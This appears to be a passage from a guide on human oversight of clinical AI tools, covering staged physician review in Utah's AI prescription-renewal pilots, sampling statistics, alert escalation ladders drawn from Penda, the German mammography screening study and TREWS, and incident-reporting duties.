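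2. If it doesn't fit, compare the harm from errors with the harm from delay. Where errors do more harm, require approval before issue. Where delay does more harm, let the decision go ahead and rely on automatic checks and fixed limits to stop the worst errors.
3. Multiply the number of decisions by the minutes each one takes to read. If reviewers don't have those hours, remove drugs or patient groups from the system until they do. Telling reviewers to read faster only hides the shortage.
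4. Read just a sample where a single error does little harm, or where enough reviewed cases have shown that serious errors are rare.
5. Treat an unknown error rate as a high one. A new system should start with stricter review than it will probably need.

For the comparison in step 2, approval before issue does more good than harm if

p × c × H > d

where p is the share of decisions with a serious error, c is the share of those errors that the reviewer would catch, H is the harm from one such error, and d is the harm from making one patient wait. H and d have to be in the same unit, such as "one patient waiting one day", which makes d equal to one for a day's wait.

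Suppose one renewal in 1,000 contains a serious error, the reviewer catches half of these errors, and the hospital considers such an error 500 times as bad as a day's wait. Holding every renewal for a day would then prevent, on average, harm equivalent to 0.001 × 0.5 × 500, or 0.25, days of waiting per renewal. That is less than the one-day wait it would cause, so it would do more harm than good. But if the error rate is one in 50 for a particular group, the harm prevented is equivalent to a five-day wait, and the hospital should hold that group's renewals.

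The figure of 500 is a judgement, and two sensible physicians could easily differ by a factor of ten. Writing it down at least lets them see what they disagree about. The reviewer's time also belongs in the comparison, because 100 hours spent reading could instead be used for 300 appointments of 20 minutes each.

| Decision | Worst plausible error | Reversal window | Harm from waiting a day | Arrangement |
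|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing an antihistamine | Drowsiness | Days | Slight | Monthly sample |
| Renewing lisinopril for a woman under 55 who has run out | Harm to a fetus | Hours, if she collects it today | Usually slight | Approval before issue |
| Renewing an anticoagulant | Major bleeding | Hours to days | Possibly a stroke | Approval within a few hours, with an on-call physician as backup |
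| Renewing a statin | Muscle damage | Weeks | Slight | Weekly review, then a sample |
| Setting an insulin pump's next dose | Dangerously low blood sugar | Minutes | Severe | Automatic limits, with review afterwards |

The harm from delay also depends on local rules. In a May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) notes that a pharmacist in Utah may already dispense an emergency refill of up to 30 days without the prescriber's authorisation. The drug must not be a controlled substance, and the patient must already be using it and have it on file at that pharmacy. A patient whose AI renewal is waiting for a physician may therefore have another way to get the drug, which makes requiring approval before issue less harmful in Utah than in a state without such a rule.

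The memo also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take medicines as prescribed. This is a reason to make renewals quick, but the figure covers all causes, including side effects and forgetting. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle said that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. Even that share includes patients who can't afford the drug, so an hour's wait for a physician accounts for very little of it.

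### Utah's three phases

Doctronic's agreement with the state, signed in October 2025, divides the pilot into three phases. For the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the system sends renewals directly to the pharmacy, and physicians review every one afterwards. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. This last phase also includes a quarterly analysis of the cases that the system passed to a physician and an annual review of outcomes.

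The agreement names the measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the system and how often pharmacists refer a renewal to a physician, but it sets no threshold for moving to the next phase.

Later Utah agreements do set figures. The Utah Department of Commerce describes one with Legion Health, whose system renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. The system must pass a case to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects. Nolla Health's system goes further than either renewal service by writing first prescriptions, though only for eight topical acne medicines. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives the number of patients in each phase, and Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) gives the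 conditions for moving to the next phase.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before issue | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Condition for moving on | No figure | Over 98% agreement | At least 95% agreement and no missed mandatory referral to a physician |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Next 400 patients, weekly |
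| Condition for moving on | No figure | Over 99% agreement | Same as before |
| Sampling | 5–10% a month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% a month |

Acne creams rarely do lasting harm, so a lower pass mark and a shorter first phase make sense for Nolla. A weekly review is also reasonable for a drug whose usual side effects are redness and peeling.

Several accounts of the Doctronic pilot describe a stricter first phase than the signed agreement does. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, reports that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* gives the same rule. The agreement sets the figure at 250 patients and doesn't mention classes. A JAMA Health Forum commentary, *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*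 (2026), also gives 250 patients. The state can amend the plan in writing, but its later letter to the medical board still describes a single first phase for the whole pilot. The agreement is the better authority, so 250 patients in total is almost certainly right.

The difference matters a great deal for the less common drugs, and the version reported in the press would have been the better test. The agreement's drug list has at least nine broad classes, so under a rule of 250 per class, physicians would have had to approve at least 2,250 prescriptions before they were issued. Under the actual rule, if 3% of the first 250 patients take an anticoagulant, physicians will see only seven or eight such cases before the system may renew anticoagulants by itself. Eight cases without an error are consistent with a true error rate of about 30%.

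Pavelle says that many patients return almost immediately to renew a second or third drug, so there are more decisions than patients. Physicians therefore have more than 250 decisions to review, but the extra ones add less evidence than new patients would, because one wrong answer about kidney disease can lead to errors in all three of a patient's renewals.

### Doctronic's first five months

The state published a data sheet in May 2026 on the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The agreement rates of 91% for recommended renewals and 69% for referrals come from this sheet.

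Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but reports only percentages, so the number of cases is unclear. The table below shows what the percentages would mean if the sample had been 250 cases.

| | Cases |
|---|---|
| The system recommended renewal | 180 |
| First physician agreed | 164 |
| First physician wanted more information, second physician agreed with the system | 11 |
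| Neither physician agreed | 5 |
| The system passed the case to a physician | 70 |
| Physician agreed that this was appropriate | 48 |
| Physician found it too cautious | 22 |

With 180 recommendations, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 86% to 94%. With only 45, the range would be roughly 80% to 96%.

The sheet also gives a higher figure of 97%, and Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) leads with it. This is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians approved. The second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had asked for more information, so her review could only raise the figure. She would probably have questioned some of the 164 approved cases if she had reviewed those too. If she were as strict as the first physician and questioned 9% of all recommendations, about 85% would have both physicians' approval. The approval rate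 for the same system could therefore be 97%, 91% or 85%, depending on whether it counts approval by at least one physician, by the first, or by both.

Whether a system like this would pass depends on which figure is used. At 91% agreement, Doctronic's system would fail both Nolla's test and Legion's, while at 97% it would pass only Nolla's. If referrals that physicians found too cautious count as disagreements, the overall figure falls to about 85%. An agreement that sets a pass mark should therefore specify who reviews, what counts as a disagreement, and whether a second opinion can overturn one.

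In *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the medical board, the State of Utah says that clinicians agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. If so, some of the 9% is only ordinary variation between physicians, who often differ about how much information they need before renewing a drug. The published percentages can't show whether the state is right, because the second physician saw only disputed cases. A fair test would have two physicians read the same randomly chosen cases without seeing the system's answer or each other's.

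Agreement is also a poor guide to how dangerous the disputed cases were, but the evidence on that is somewhat reassuring. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated each disagreement it reported as no risk, minor risk, or minor to moderate risk. A third-party adversarial test found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the chance of harm to typical users.

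These ratings come from the company, but the state has since begun an independent evaluation. Utah has also arranged outside evaluators for its newer pilots, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026).

Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase about seven months after launch, with a physician approving every renewal. The article describes a second phase in which 10% of cases are reviewed, but the agreement calls for reviewing every case in that phase for 1,000 patients.

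The slow progress may mean that the state is being careful or that few patients have signed up. If the pilot hadn't reached 250 patients in seven months, it was seeing fewer than 36 a month. At that pace, the 1,000 patients in the second phase would take more than two years. The agreement lasts 12 months and allows one extension of up to 12 more, so the pilot could end before anyone learns how the system performs when only a sample is reviewed.

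### What 250 cases can show

Suppose physicians review the first 250 cases and find no serious errors. The true rate of serious errors could still be about 1.2%, because a system with that rate has about a 5% chance of making no serious errors in 250 cases. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

| Cases reviewed without a serious error | True rate could still be | Serious errors a day at that rate, with 400 renewals |
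|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 12 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 5 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 2 or 3 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 1 |

The real rate is probably well below these limits. But a state that ends approval after 250 cases with no serious errors has not ruled out five a day in a busy service. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers notice every serious error.

Legion's tests are easier to judge because they come with figures. The system can have at most four disagreements in 250 requests to get over 98% agreement, and at most nine in 1,000 to get over 99%. Here is how often systems of different quality would pass.

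| True disagreement rate | Chance of passing the test on 250 | Chance of passing the test on 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | under 1% |
| 3% | 13% | almost none |

About one in eight systems with a 3% disagreement rate would pass the first test by luck. Almost none would pass the second, so together the tests are good at keeping mediocre systems out of the sampling phase.

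However, the system sends out its own renewals during the second test. If it has a 3% disagreement rate, about 30 patients will receive a renewal that a physician would have questioned. The state could cut this to about ten by ending the test at the tenth disagreement, when the system can no longer pass. On average, this would happen after about 333 requests. The first test can end at the fifth disagreement for the same reason, though no patient is at risk there as long as the physician catches the errors.

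Good systems can also fail these tests. One with a 1% disagreement rate fails the second test more often than it passes, even if every disagreement is trivial. Reviewing another 1,000 cases after a narrow failure would be reasonable, but the state should set the rule for this beforehand, because a company that can keep retaking the test will eventually pass by luck.

Nolla's pass mark, 95% agreement with physicians on 100 patients, is looser. Assuming one prescription per patient, a system that physicians disagree with 8% of the time has an 18% chance of passing. That may be acceptable for acne creams.

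Its other condition is that the system must not miss any patient it has to refer to a physician. How strict a test this is depends on how many such patients turn up. If only ten of the 100 need a referral and the system catches all ten, it could still be missing about a quarter of such patients in the long run. Nolla could test this much more thoroughly with a few hundred invented patients, each with a condition that rules the drug out. Legion could do the same with invented patients who mention suicidal thoughts indirectly, since few real ones may appear in its first 250 requests.

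### What a 10% sample misses

If Doctronic's system reached the third phase and made 1,000 decisions a month, one of them a serious error, a 10% sample would have a one-in-ten chance of including that month's error. On average, reviewers would take ten months to find their first serious error, by which time the system would have made serious errors in ten patients' care. There is a 28% chance that they would find none in a full year.

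The agreement allows a sample as small as 5%, which makes the average wait 20 months. Reviewers are then more likely than not to find nothing in a year of sampling. If reviewers overlook a quarter of the errors they read, the average wait for a 10% sample rises from 10 months to more than 13. Any of these waits could easily exceed the time left in a 12-month pilot when sampling starts.

This table shows how many random cases a hospital must read for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error of a given kind.

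| How common the error is | Cases to read | Physician time at six minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 60 | 6 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 30 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 300 hours |

A monthly sample of 100 works well for finding common errors. If an update raises the error rate from 2% to 10%, the next sample will probably contain about ten errors instead of two. A chart that adds up monthly results can reveal smaller changes. But a sample with no errors is almost no evidence that rare and serious errors are absent, so a hospital has to find those through reports and linked records.

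A fixed percentage also gives too little information in a small service and perhaps more than necessary in a large one. Ten per cent of 50 renewals a month is five cases, too few to learn much from. Ten per cent of 12,000 is 1,200 cases and 120 hours of reading. It makes more sense to set a minimum number of cases for each group of drugs, such as 60 a month, or every case if there are fewer than that.

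### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating physicians, wrote to ask for the pilot's immediate suspension pending further discussion. The board said it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, in which the prescriber adjusts the dose, looks for side effects and new drug interactions, and checks that the drug still works. Without this, it said, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

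The state refused the next day. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, 2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a licensed physician was approving every renewal. They also said the system asks about side effects and interactions, and patients must see a physician at regular intervals. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, but the officials objected that such recommendations should come from public meetings.

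As long as a physician approves each renewal, the state has a fairly strong case against suspending the pilot. A patient in the pilot gets a physician's review and a set of questions that a busy practice might skip. According to the May memo, covering clinicians in ordinary primary care often work through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. The board compared the system with careful practice, which does exist, but the state's comparison with common practice is a better guide to what patients would get if the pilot stopped.

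But the state's reply depends on a safeguard that the pilot is designed to remove. In the second phase, patients can take the tablets before any physician has read the case. In its letter, the state says review will come "soon after" issue, but the agreement sets no deadline. Physicians who read each case the same evening could correct many errors before the patient takes the first tablet, but if they read a month's cases together, most patients will already be taking the drug. Before the second phase starts, the state should set a review deadline in hours.

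The board's worry about outdated treatment also applies when a physician approves each prescription before it is issued. A physician who sees only the system's interview and a list of past prescriptions may not know that the patient's kidney function has worsened. The memo accepts that this kind of information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. It defends the pilot partly on the ground that the drug list excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring. But it also calls for blood tests before the system may renew anticoagulants or the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone, and both were on the list. For these drugs, the physician needs the test result more than extra time to review the case.

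The American College of Physicians (2026) shared the board's concern. In a June letter, it urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

The state later addressed some of the board's complaints. It set up a joint working group with the board, asked for help assessing about 40 new pilot proposals, and dropped two drugs from Doctronic's list, according to HealthDay. Nolla met the board before its pilot won approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the review of its prescriptions. This last change may be the most useful, because Doctronic's physicians were checking their own company's product.

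### Relaxing review for one drug at a time

Utah's agreements relax review for the whole system at once, while the May memo proposes tighter limits for the riskier drugs. It would remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. For the main anticoagulants, it proposes questions about bleeding before every refill, a first supply of 30 days, a physician visit at about 90 days and a physician's review twice a year after that. Anyone who reports a sign of bleeding would go to a physician.

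The same idea could determine when each drug moves from physician approval to review after issue. Antihistamines could move once physicians have approved 100 renewals without a serious error. Lisinopril for women under 55 could stay under approval until the service has reliable information about pregnancy, regardless of how many renewals seem to go well, because without that information reviewers can't tell when the drug has been renewed for a pregnant patient. Anticoagulants could need 1,000 renewals without a serious error, and if the service never handles that many, a physician can keep approving them with little extra work.

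The service also needs a rule for returning to physician approval before issue. One serious error could bring back that requirement for the drug involved until someone has found the cause. A software change should also bring it back for a while, because the earlier cases tested a different version. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found 31% of its referrals too cautious. In the example of 250 cases, a perfect adjustment would stop the 22 overly cautious referrals and keep the 48 appropriate ones. A real adjustment will probably stop a few of the 48 as well. For the kinds of case the system no longer refers, physicians should approve renewals before issue, even if the system as a whole has moved to a later phase.

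A small service may not need to relax review at all. If Doctronic's pilot is seeing 36 patients a month with one renewal each, a physician can read every case in less than four hours. Reviewing a 10% sample instead would save about three hours and leave 32 patients' renewals unread.

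## Notifying people when a recommendation is ignored or wrongly followed

A physician who reads every prescription renewal can still approve one without the potassium test the protocol requires. Nobody else will know unless software checks her approval against the protocol and alerts someone. The alert helps that patient only if it reaches someone who can still act.

### Detecting a departure

Early in 2025, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen came to one of the Penda clinics in Nairobi. AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes, issued several red alerts recommending that the clinician reassess the child's breathing and give oxygen. The infant died. Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the clinician had seen the alerts, because the software did not yet record whether clinicians had acknowledged alerts and the red alerts did not reliably appear on screen.

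This uncertainty makes it hard to protect the next infant. If the clinician read the alerts and disagreed, someone should discuss the case with them. If the alerts never appeared, an engineer has to fix the software, and more training for the clinician would not help.

A hospital can distinguish these cases if its software records a separate time for each event.

| What happened | Signs in the log | Data needed |
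|---|---|---|
| A clinician refused the recommendation | Someone opened the alert, then declined it or ordered something else | Who responded, when, what they ordered and any reason they gave |
| Nobody saw the alert | The software created it, but it never appeared to anyone treating the patient | Time created, time displayed, which screen, and who was logged in |
| Someone saw it too late | Someone opened it after the patient had left or received the wrong treatment | Time opened, and the actual time of the treatment or departure |
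| Someone followed it without a required check | Someone accepted it, with no record of the check beforehand | The protocol as it stood that day, time of acceptance, and time of the check |

A record that an alert appeared doesn't prove that anyone read it, and neither does a click on "acknowledge". If a five-line warning was open for one second, the hospital should count it as unread.

Late alerts are easy to mistake for ignored ones, because the time on a note may not be the time of the care. Some Penda clinicians wrote their notes after sending patients to collect their medicines, so the advice came after the decision. In the log, these cases look the same as those where a clinician read an alert in time and ignored it. Comparing the time of the alert with the pharmacy's record of when it handed over the medicine would distinguish the two.

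Clinicians also refuse advice by doing something else without pressing a "decline" button. Penda detects this by rerunning the check whenever the clinician changes an entry. If the last result for any part of the visit is still red, the visit counts as "left in red". Korom and colleagues note that a high left-in-red rate could mean clinicians were not seeing the alerts, not reading them or deliberately rejecting them, so the rate has to be combined with the display times. A clinician could also clear an alert by rewording the note without changing the patient's care.

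The hardest departure to detect is a recommendation that someone followed too readily, because an accepted recommendation normally looks like a success. Suppose the sepsis protocol says to check for dialysis before giving fluids. A nurse accepts the alert at 14:05 and starts fluids at 14:10 without recording a check. To detect this, the software needs the protocol written as a testable rule that sends a message if someone starts fluids and nobody has recorded a dialysis check since the alert. The message should be phrased as a question, because the nurse may have checked without writing it down.

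Penda also ran AI Consult silently for clinicians without access to it, logging the alerts they would have seen. This *shadow mode* gives a baseline. At first, both groups left about 35–40% of visits in red, so showing the alerts was making little difference.

### A notification ladder

A *notification ladder* lists who is told when a recommendation is ignored or wrongly followed, in what order and by when. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into a layer that corrects single outputs in real time, one that changes the system and one that enforces rules. People in these layers need different messages because, for example, a nurse needs to know which patient is in danger and a developer needs to know the software version.

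| Who | Trigger | Deadline | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician | An urgent alert has no response, or an order lacks a required check | At once | The patient, the finding, the missing step, and buttons to act or decline |
| A colleague or supervisor who can act | The clinician has not answered, time is short and the possible harm is serious | Minutes, calculated as below | The same facts, whom the software has already contacted, and what to do now |
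| The safety team | Any departure | Daily list for serious risks, weekly for the rest | The recommendation, the response, any reason, the times, and the patient's condition since |
| The developer | The advice looks wrong, or an alert failed to appear | The same day if other patients are at risk, otherwise weekly | Software version, input and output, without the patient's name |
| The regulator | A death or serious injury that the system may have contributed to | Set by law | The product, the event and the outcome |
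| The patient | The departure may have caused harm, or the patient needs to do something | At once if the patient must act, otherwise within days | What happened, what to do now, and whom to call |

These deadlines are suggestions, except for the regulator's. A hospital can set its own by counting back from the point when help would come too late. Suppose it wants patients with suspected sepsis to get antibiotics within 60 minutes of the alert. Preparing and starting the drug takes 20 minutes, and a physician needs 15 to arrive and examine the patient, so the message must reach the physician by minute 25. If it goes first to the charge nurse, who has ten minutes to answer, it must reach her by minute 15. The bedside nurse therefore has 15 minutes to respond before the message goes to the charge nurse.

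A message to the charge nurse might read: "Bed 12, sepsis alert at 14:00, no response. Blood pressure 84/50. Nurse contacted at 14:00 and 14:08. Please see the patient or call the emergency physician by 14:25." If the message said only "Overdue alert, bed 12", the charge nurse would have to use some of the remaining time to look up everything else.

When someone has followed a recommendation without a required check, how quickly they need to be notified depends on when the treatment starts. The dialysis question should reach the nurse as soon as the fluids start, and a physician a few minutes later if nobody answers. For a prescription renewal, the message should arrive before the patient takes the first tablet, so sending it the same afternoon is usually soon enough.

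When a recommendation is ignored or wrongly followed in one patient's care, a clinician who knows the case should tell the patient. If the incident caused no harm and needs no action, the safety team can keep it on its list without notifying the patient, since a message about every late response would alarm people needlessly. Faults that affect many patients need the larger look-back already described.

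### The safety net in German breast screening

A system can also prompt people to reconsider a decision immediately after they make it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement at 12 German screening sites. The study, PRAIM, ran from July 2021 to February 2023.

Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either finds something suspicious, a group of radiologists discusses the case and decides whether to recall her for more tests. The AI software, made by the company Vara, gives no warning while the radiologist is reading a scan. If the radiologist calls the scan normal and the AI has rated it highly suspicious, a prompt called the safety net marks the suspicious area. The radiologist must then accept or reject the suggestion.

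| Step | Number of women |
|---|---|
| Screened with the AI viewer in use by at least one radiologist | 260,739 |
| AI rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist called it normal and saw the prompt | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the suggestion | 1,077 |
| Recalled for tests | 541 |
| Diagnosed with breast cancer | 204 |

This kind of notification is efficient. A prompt appeared for about one woman in 117, and about one prompt in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. The software can detect disagreement directly because the radiologist has already recorded an opinion. Waiting for that opinion also reduces automation bias. Scans with a prompt took longer to read, with a median of 99 seconds compared with 30 seconds for scans on which the AI made no recommendation.

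Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. This may be slightly overstated, because the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Of the 204, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become invasive, so finding it does not help every patient.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled about the same share of women. The study was observational, and radiologists chose which viewer to use for each scan. Some used the AI viewer for scans that the AI had labelled normal, then switched to other software for the rest. Random assignment would have prevented this. The researchers corrected for it instead, and their checks suggest that the correction worked. Some of the researchers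 work for Vara.

Switching viewers also turned off the safety net. The AI rated 3,140 scans in the comparison group highly suspicious, but no radiologist could have received a prompt about them. Radiologists will have found the problem unaided in some of these cases. A hospital should still make sure that its warnings appear in whatever software its staff prefer.

Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 prompts. The study can't show how many of these women had cancer, and the researchers expect to learn more from two to three years of follow-up.

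### AI Consult after the first month

Penda's alerts had little effect in the first month, although its managers found that most of them were good. The managers cut the software's average response time to under three seconds and chose respected clinicians at each clinic to coach colleagues. They also told every clinician their left-in-red rate and how it compared with their peers'. Many clinicians were surprised by how they compared.

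The left-in-red rate then fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who couldn't. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with the tool, which could be due to chance. The 13% reduction mentioned earlier came later. Penda had assigned clinicians at random, so its comparison is stronger evidence than PRAIM's, but it can't separate the effect of coaching from that of faster software. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

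Clinicians also began to avoid the mistakes that set off alerts. The share of visits with a red result on the first check fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool and hardly changed in the other group. However, the median visit was longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

A clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) about a time she heeded an alert. While examining an infant, she heard a whoosh through her stethoscope. With the tool checking her work, she referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She said she would have missed it on any other day.

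The later randomised trial shows why a story like this can't show whether patients do better overall. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

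Expert reviewers examined 1,000 of the trial's red alerts. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. If a log's only options were "accepted" and "declined", more than half of the responses would be recorded inaccurately. The reviewers thought most of the clinicians' choices were unjustified. The trial added no incentives to follow the alerts, which may be one reason clinicians so rarely followed the advice fully.

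### Late responses to the TREWS sepsis alert

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS, is an older example from Johns Hopkins, and its main results date from 2022. It warned clinicians about patients who might have sepsis and asked them to enter an evaluation. In two years of data from five hospitals, it produced 31,591 alerts, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. For every 100 alerts, clinicians entered:

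- 53 evaluations within an hour
- 20 more within three hours
- 16 after that
- none for the other 11.

Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

Patients seemed to do better when clinicians responded quickly to the alert. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a review, reports that among 6,877 patients with sepsis, the adjusted risk of death was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

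This finding is also observational, although *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a trial. Nobody assigned clinicians to respond early or late. A nurse may respond quickly because the ward is quiet, and patients on a quiet ward get better care in other ways too. Patients with unusual symptoms may get a later response and also be harder to treat. But clinicians may respond fastest to the sickest patients, which would make quick responses look less useful than they are. The study adjusted for how ill the patients were but could not measure everything else that might have affected the results.

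There is some randomised evidence that sepsis alerts speed up treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that in a trial of a different machine learning alert in Thailand, 68% of patients with sepsis in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% with standard care. This supports escalating an unanswered alert, but the trial tested the alert, not a second message to a supervisor.

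The TREWS figures also indicate roughly how many messages escalation would create. If the software had messaged a supervisor about every alert that nobody had evaluated after one hour, it would have sent about 14,800 messages in two years, or roughly four a day for each hospital if all five used TREWS throughout. A supervisor could manage that many, even if only one or two a day concerned a patient with sepsis.

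### How notification fails

At another health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic sepsis model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. The same escalation rule there would send supervisors 87 of every 100 alerts, and they would soon develop alert fatigue too and ignore the messages. When most alerts go unanswered, the hospital should first reduce the number of alerts, and until then escalate only the highest-risk ones. Penda did something similar when it stopped AI Consult from issuing red alerts for minor gaps in a patient's history.

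Messages also fail when they reach people who can't act on them. Repeatedly reminding a nurse that a patient needs antibiotics doesn't help if the nurse can't prescribe them. Nor does it help to message a physician who has gone home, or a clinician whose clinic doesn't have the recommended test. Penda had to stop its tool from recommending tests that its clinics couldn't perform. Before turning on a message, the hospital should specify what the recipient can do in response, including overnight. If the recipient can only phone someone else, the software should contact that person directly.

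The least obvious failure is pressure to comply with a system that is wrong. By the end of Penda's study, some clinicians had left-in-red rates of 0%. Reviewers in the later trial rated 42 of 1,000 red alerts as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. If the earlier alerts were about as good, a clinician who satisfied all of them would occasionally have followed bad advice or reworded a note to clear the warning. One Penda clinician complained that the tool kept flagging injections even after the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep tablets down.

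The German radiologists rejected more than half of the prompts they received. If a manager had treated each rejection as a failure, and the radiologists had responded by accepting every prompt, up to about 580 more women might have been called back for tests. This assumes that the rejected prompts would have led to recalls at the same rate as the accepted ones. Some of these women might have had cancer, but nobody knows yet how many.

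A hospital can reduce the pressure on staff to accept recommendations by leaving refusals with a recorded reason out of any individual refusal rate it shares with them. It should also send notifications when someone follows a recommendation without a required check. If supervisors hear only about refusals, staff will learn that accepting is safer for them, regardless of the effect on the patient.

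### Legal duties to report serious incidents

European and American law both require reports of serious harm, with different people responsible. The AI Act's terms below are those adopted in 2024.

| Rule | Who reports | What | Latest deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider, usually the manufacturer, to a national authority | Serious incidents | 15 days, or 10 for a death |
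| EU Medical Device Regulation, Article 87 | The manufacturer, to a national authority | Serious incidents | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat |
| US device rules, 21 CFR Part 803 | The hospital, to the manufacturer, and also to the FDA after a death | Deaths and serious injuries | 10 working days |
| US device rules, 21 CFR Part 803 | The manufacturer, to the FDA | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed |

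The time limit for reporting an event generally starts when the hospital or manufacturer learns of it, so a departure from the AI's recommendation that goes unread on a weekly list can delay a legally urgent report.

For AI software that is itself a medical device, the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights, while injuries are reported under the device regulation. The Act also requires hospitals to inform the provider immediately of a serious incident, and then the authorities. Because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, most European hospitals should follow the device regulation for now.

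The American rules count user error as one way a device can contribute to harm. A hospital therefore can't dismiss a death as outside the rules just because a nurse ignored a correct alert or a physician followed bad advice she should have checked.

These reporting duties leave large gaps. American hospitals do not have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody, and physicians' offices are exempt from the hospital's duty. Joyce and colleagues point out that many administrative and note-writing tools fall outside the FDA's authority altogether. Kenya's device regulator decided that AI Consult was also outside its scope. For these tools, a hospital should put the duty to report and its deadlines into the contract.

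### Why event reports miss the AI

Hospitals already ask staff to report errors and near misses, but few of these reports will mention an AI system. Joyce and colleagues give several reasons for this. Staff may not know that a tool in their workflow uses AI, or may blame the event on something else. An update can change the risks without anyone on the ward noticing. When a system makes the same mistake consistently, people may not recognise it as a mistake.

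Safety reports at Penda appear to have captured few of the serious warnings that clinicians left unresolved. Over ten weeks, staff filed 12 reports about patients in the study, seven of them in the group with AI Consult. That group had 12,388 visits in the last seven weeks alone. If clinicians left a red (serious) warning unresolved in about 20% of those visits, that makes nearly 2,500 visits. Most of these patients probably came to no harm, but a hospital that relied on safety reports would not have known how often its clinicians left a warning unresolved.

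The reports were still useful because Penda compared each one with the tool's log. In six of the 12 cases, the reviewers judged that the alerts might have prevented harm if the clinician had seen and followed them. In three of those six, AI Consult had been running silently, so no clinician could have mentioned its alerts in a report.

AHRQ recommends that hospitals define what counts as an AI-related safety event, add AI categories to their reporting forms and train risk managers to recognise how AI can contribute to harm or hide its source. Duke Health in North Carolina has added an AI flag to its ordinary reporting system. According to Joyce and colleagues, when someone uses the flag, a clinical reviewer, a monitor from the AI governance team and the people responsible for the tool join the usual investigation. Duke keeps a separate list of complaints that are not safety events, such as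 a confusing screen, and tracks how often problems occur with each tool and at each site.

Using the existing reporting system saves staff from learning another form, but a nurse won't flag an alert that never reached her screen. The software could help by listing every AI output about the patient from the previous 48 hours, including unopened alerts, and prompting staff to mark any that mattered.

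## Reviewing ignored and wrongly followed recommendations

A hospital's safety team learns from notifications and incident forms about cases in which someone ignored a recommendation or followed one without a required check. The team then has to work out whether each decision was reasonable, what led to it and who should change something. It also has to look for unreported cases, because staff rarely report a decision that turned out well, even if only by luck.

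### Drawing the cases

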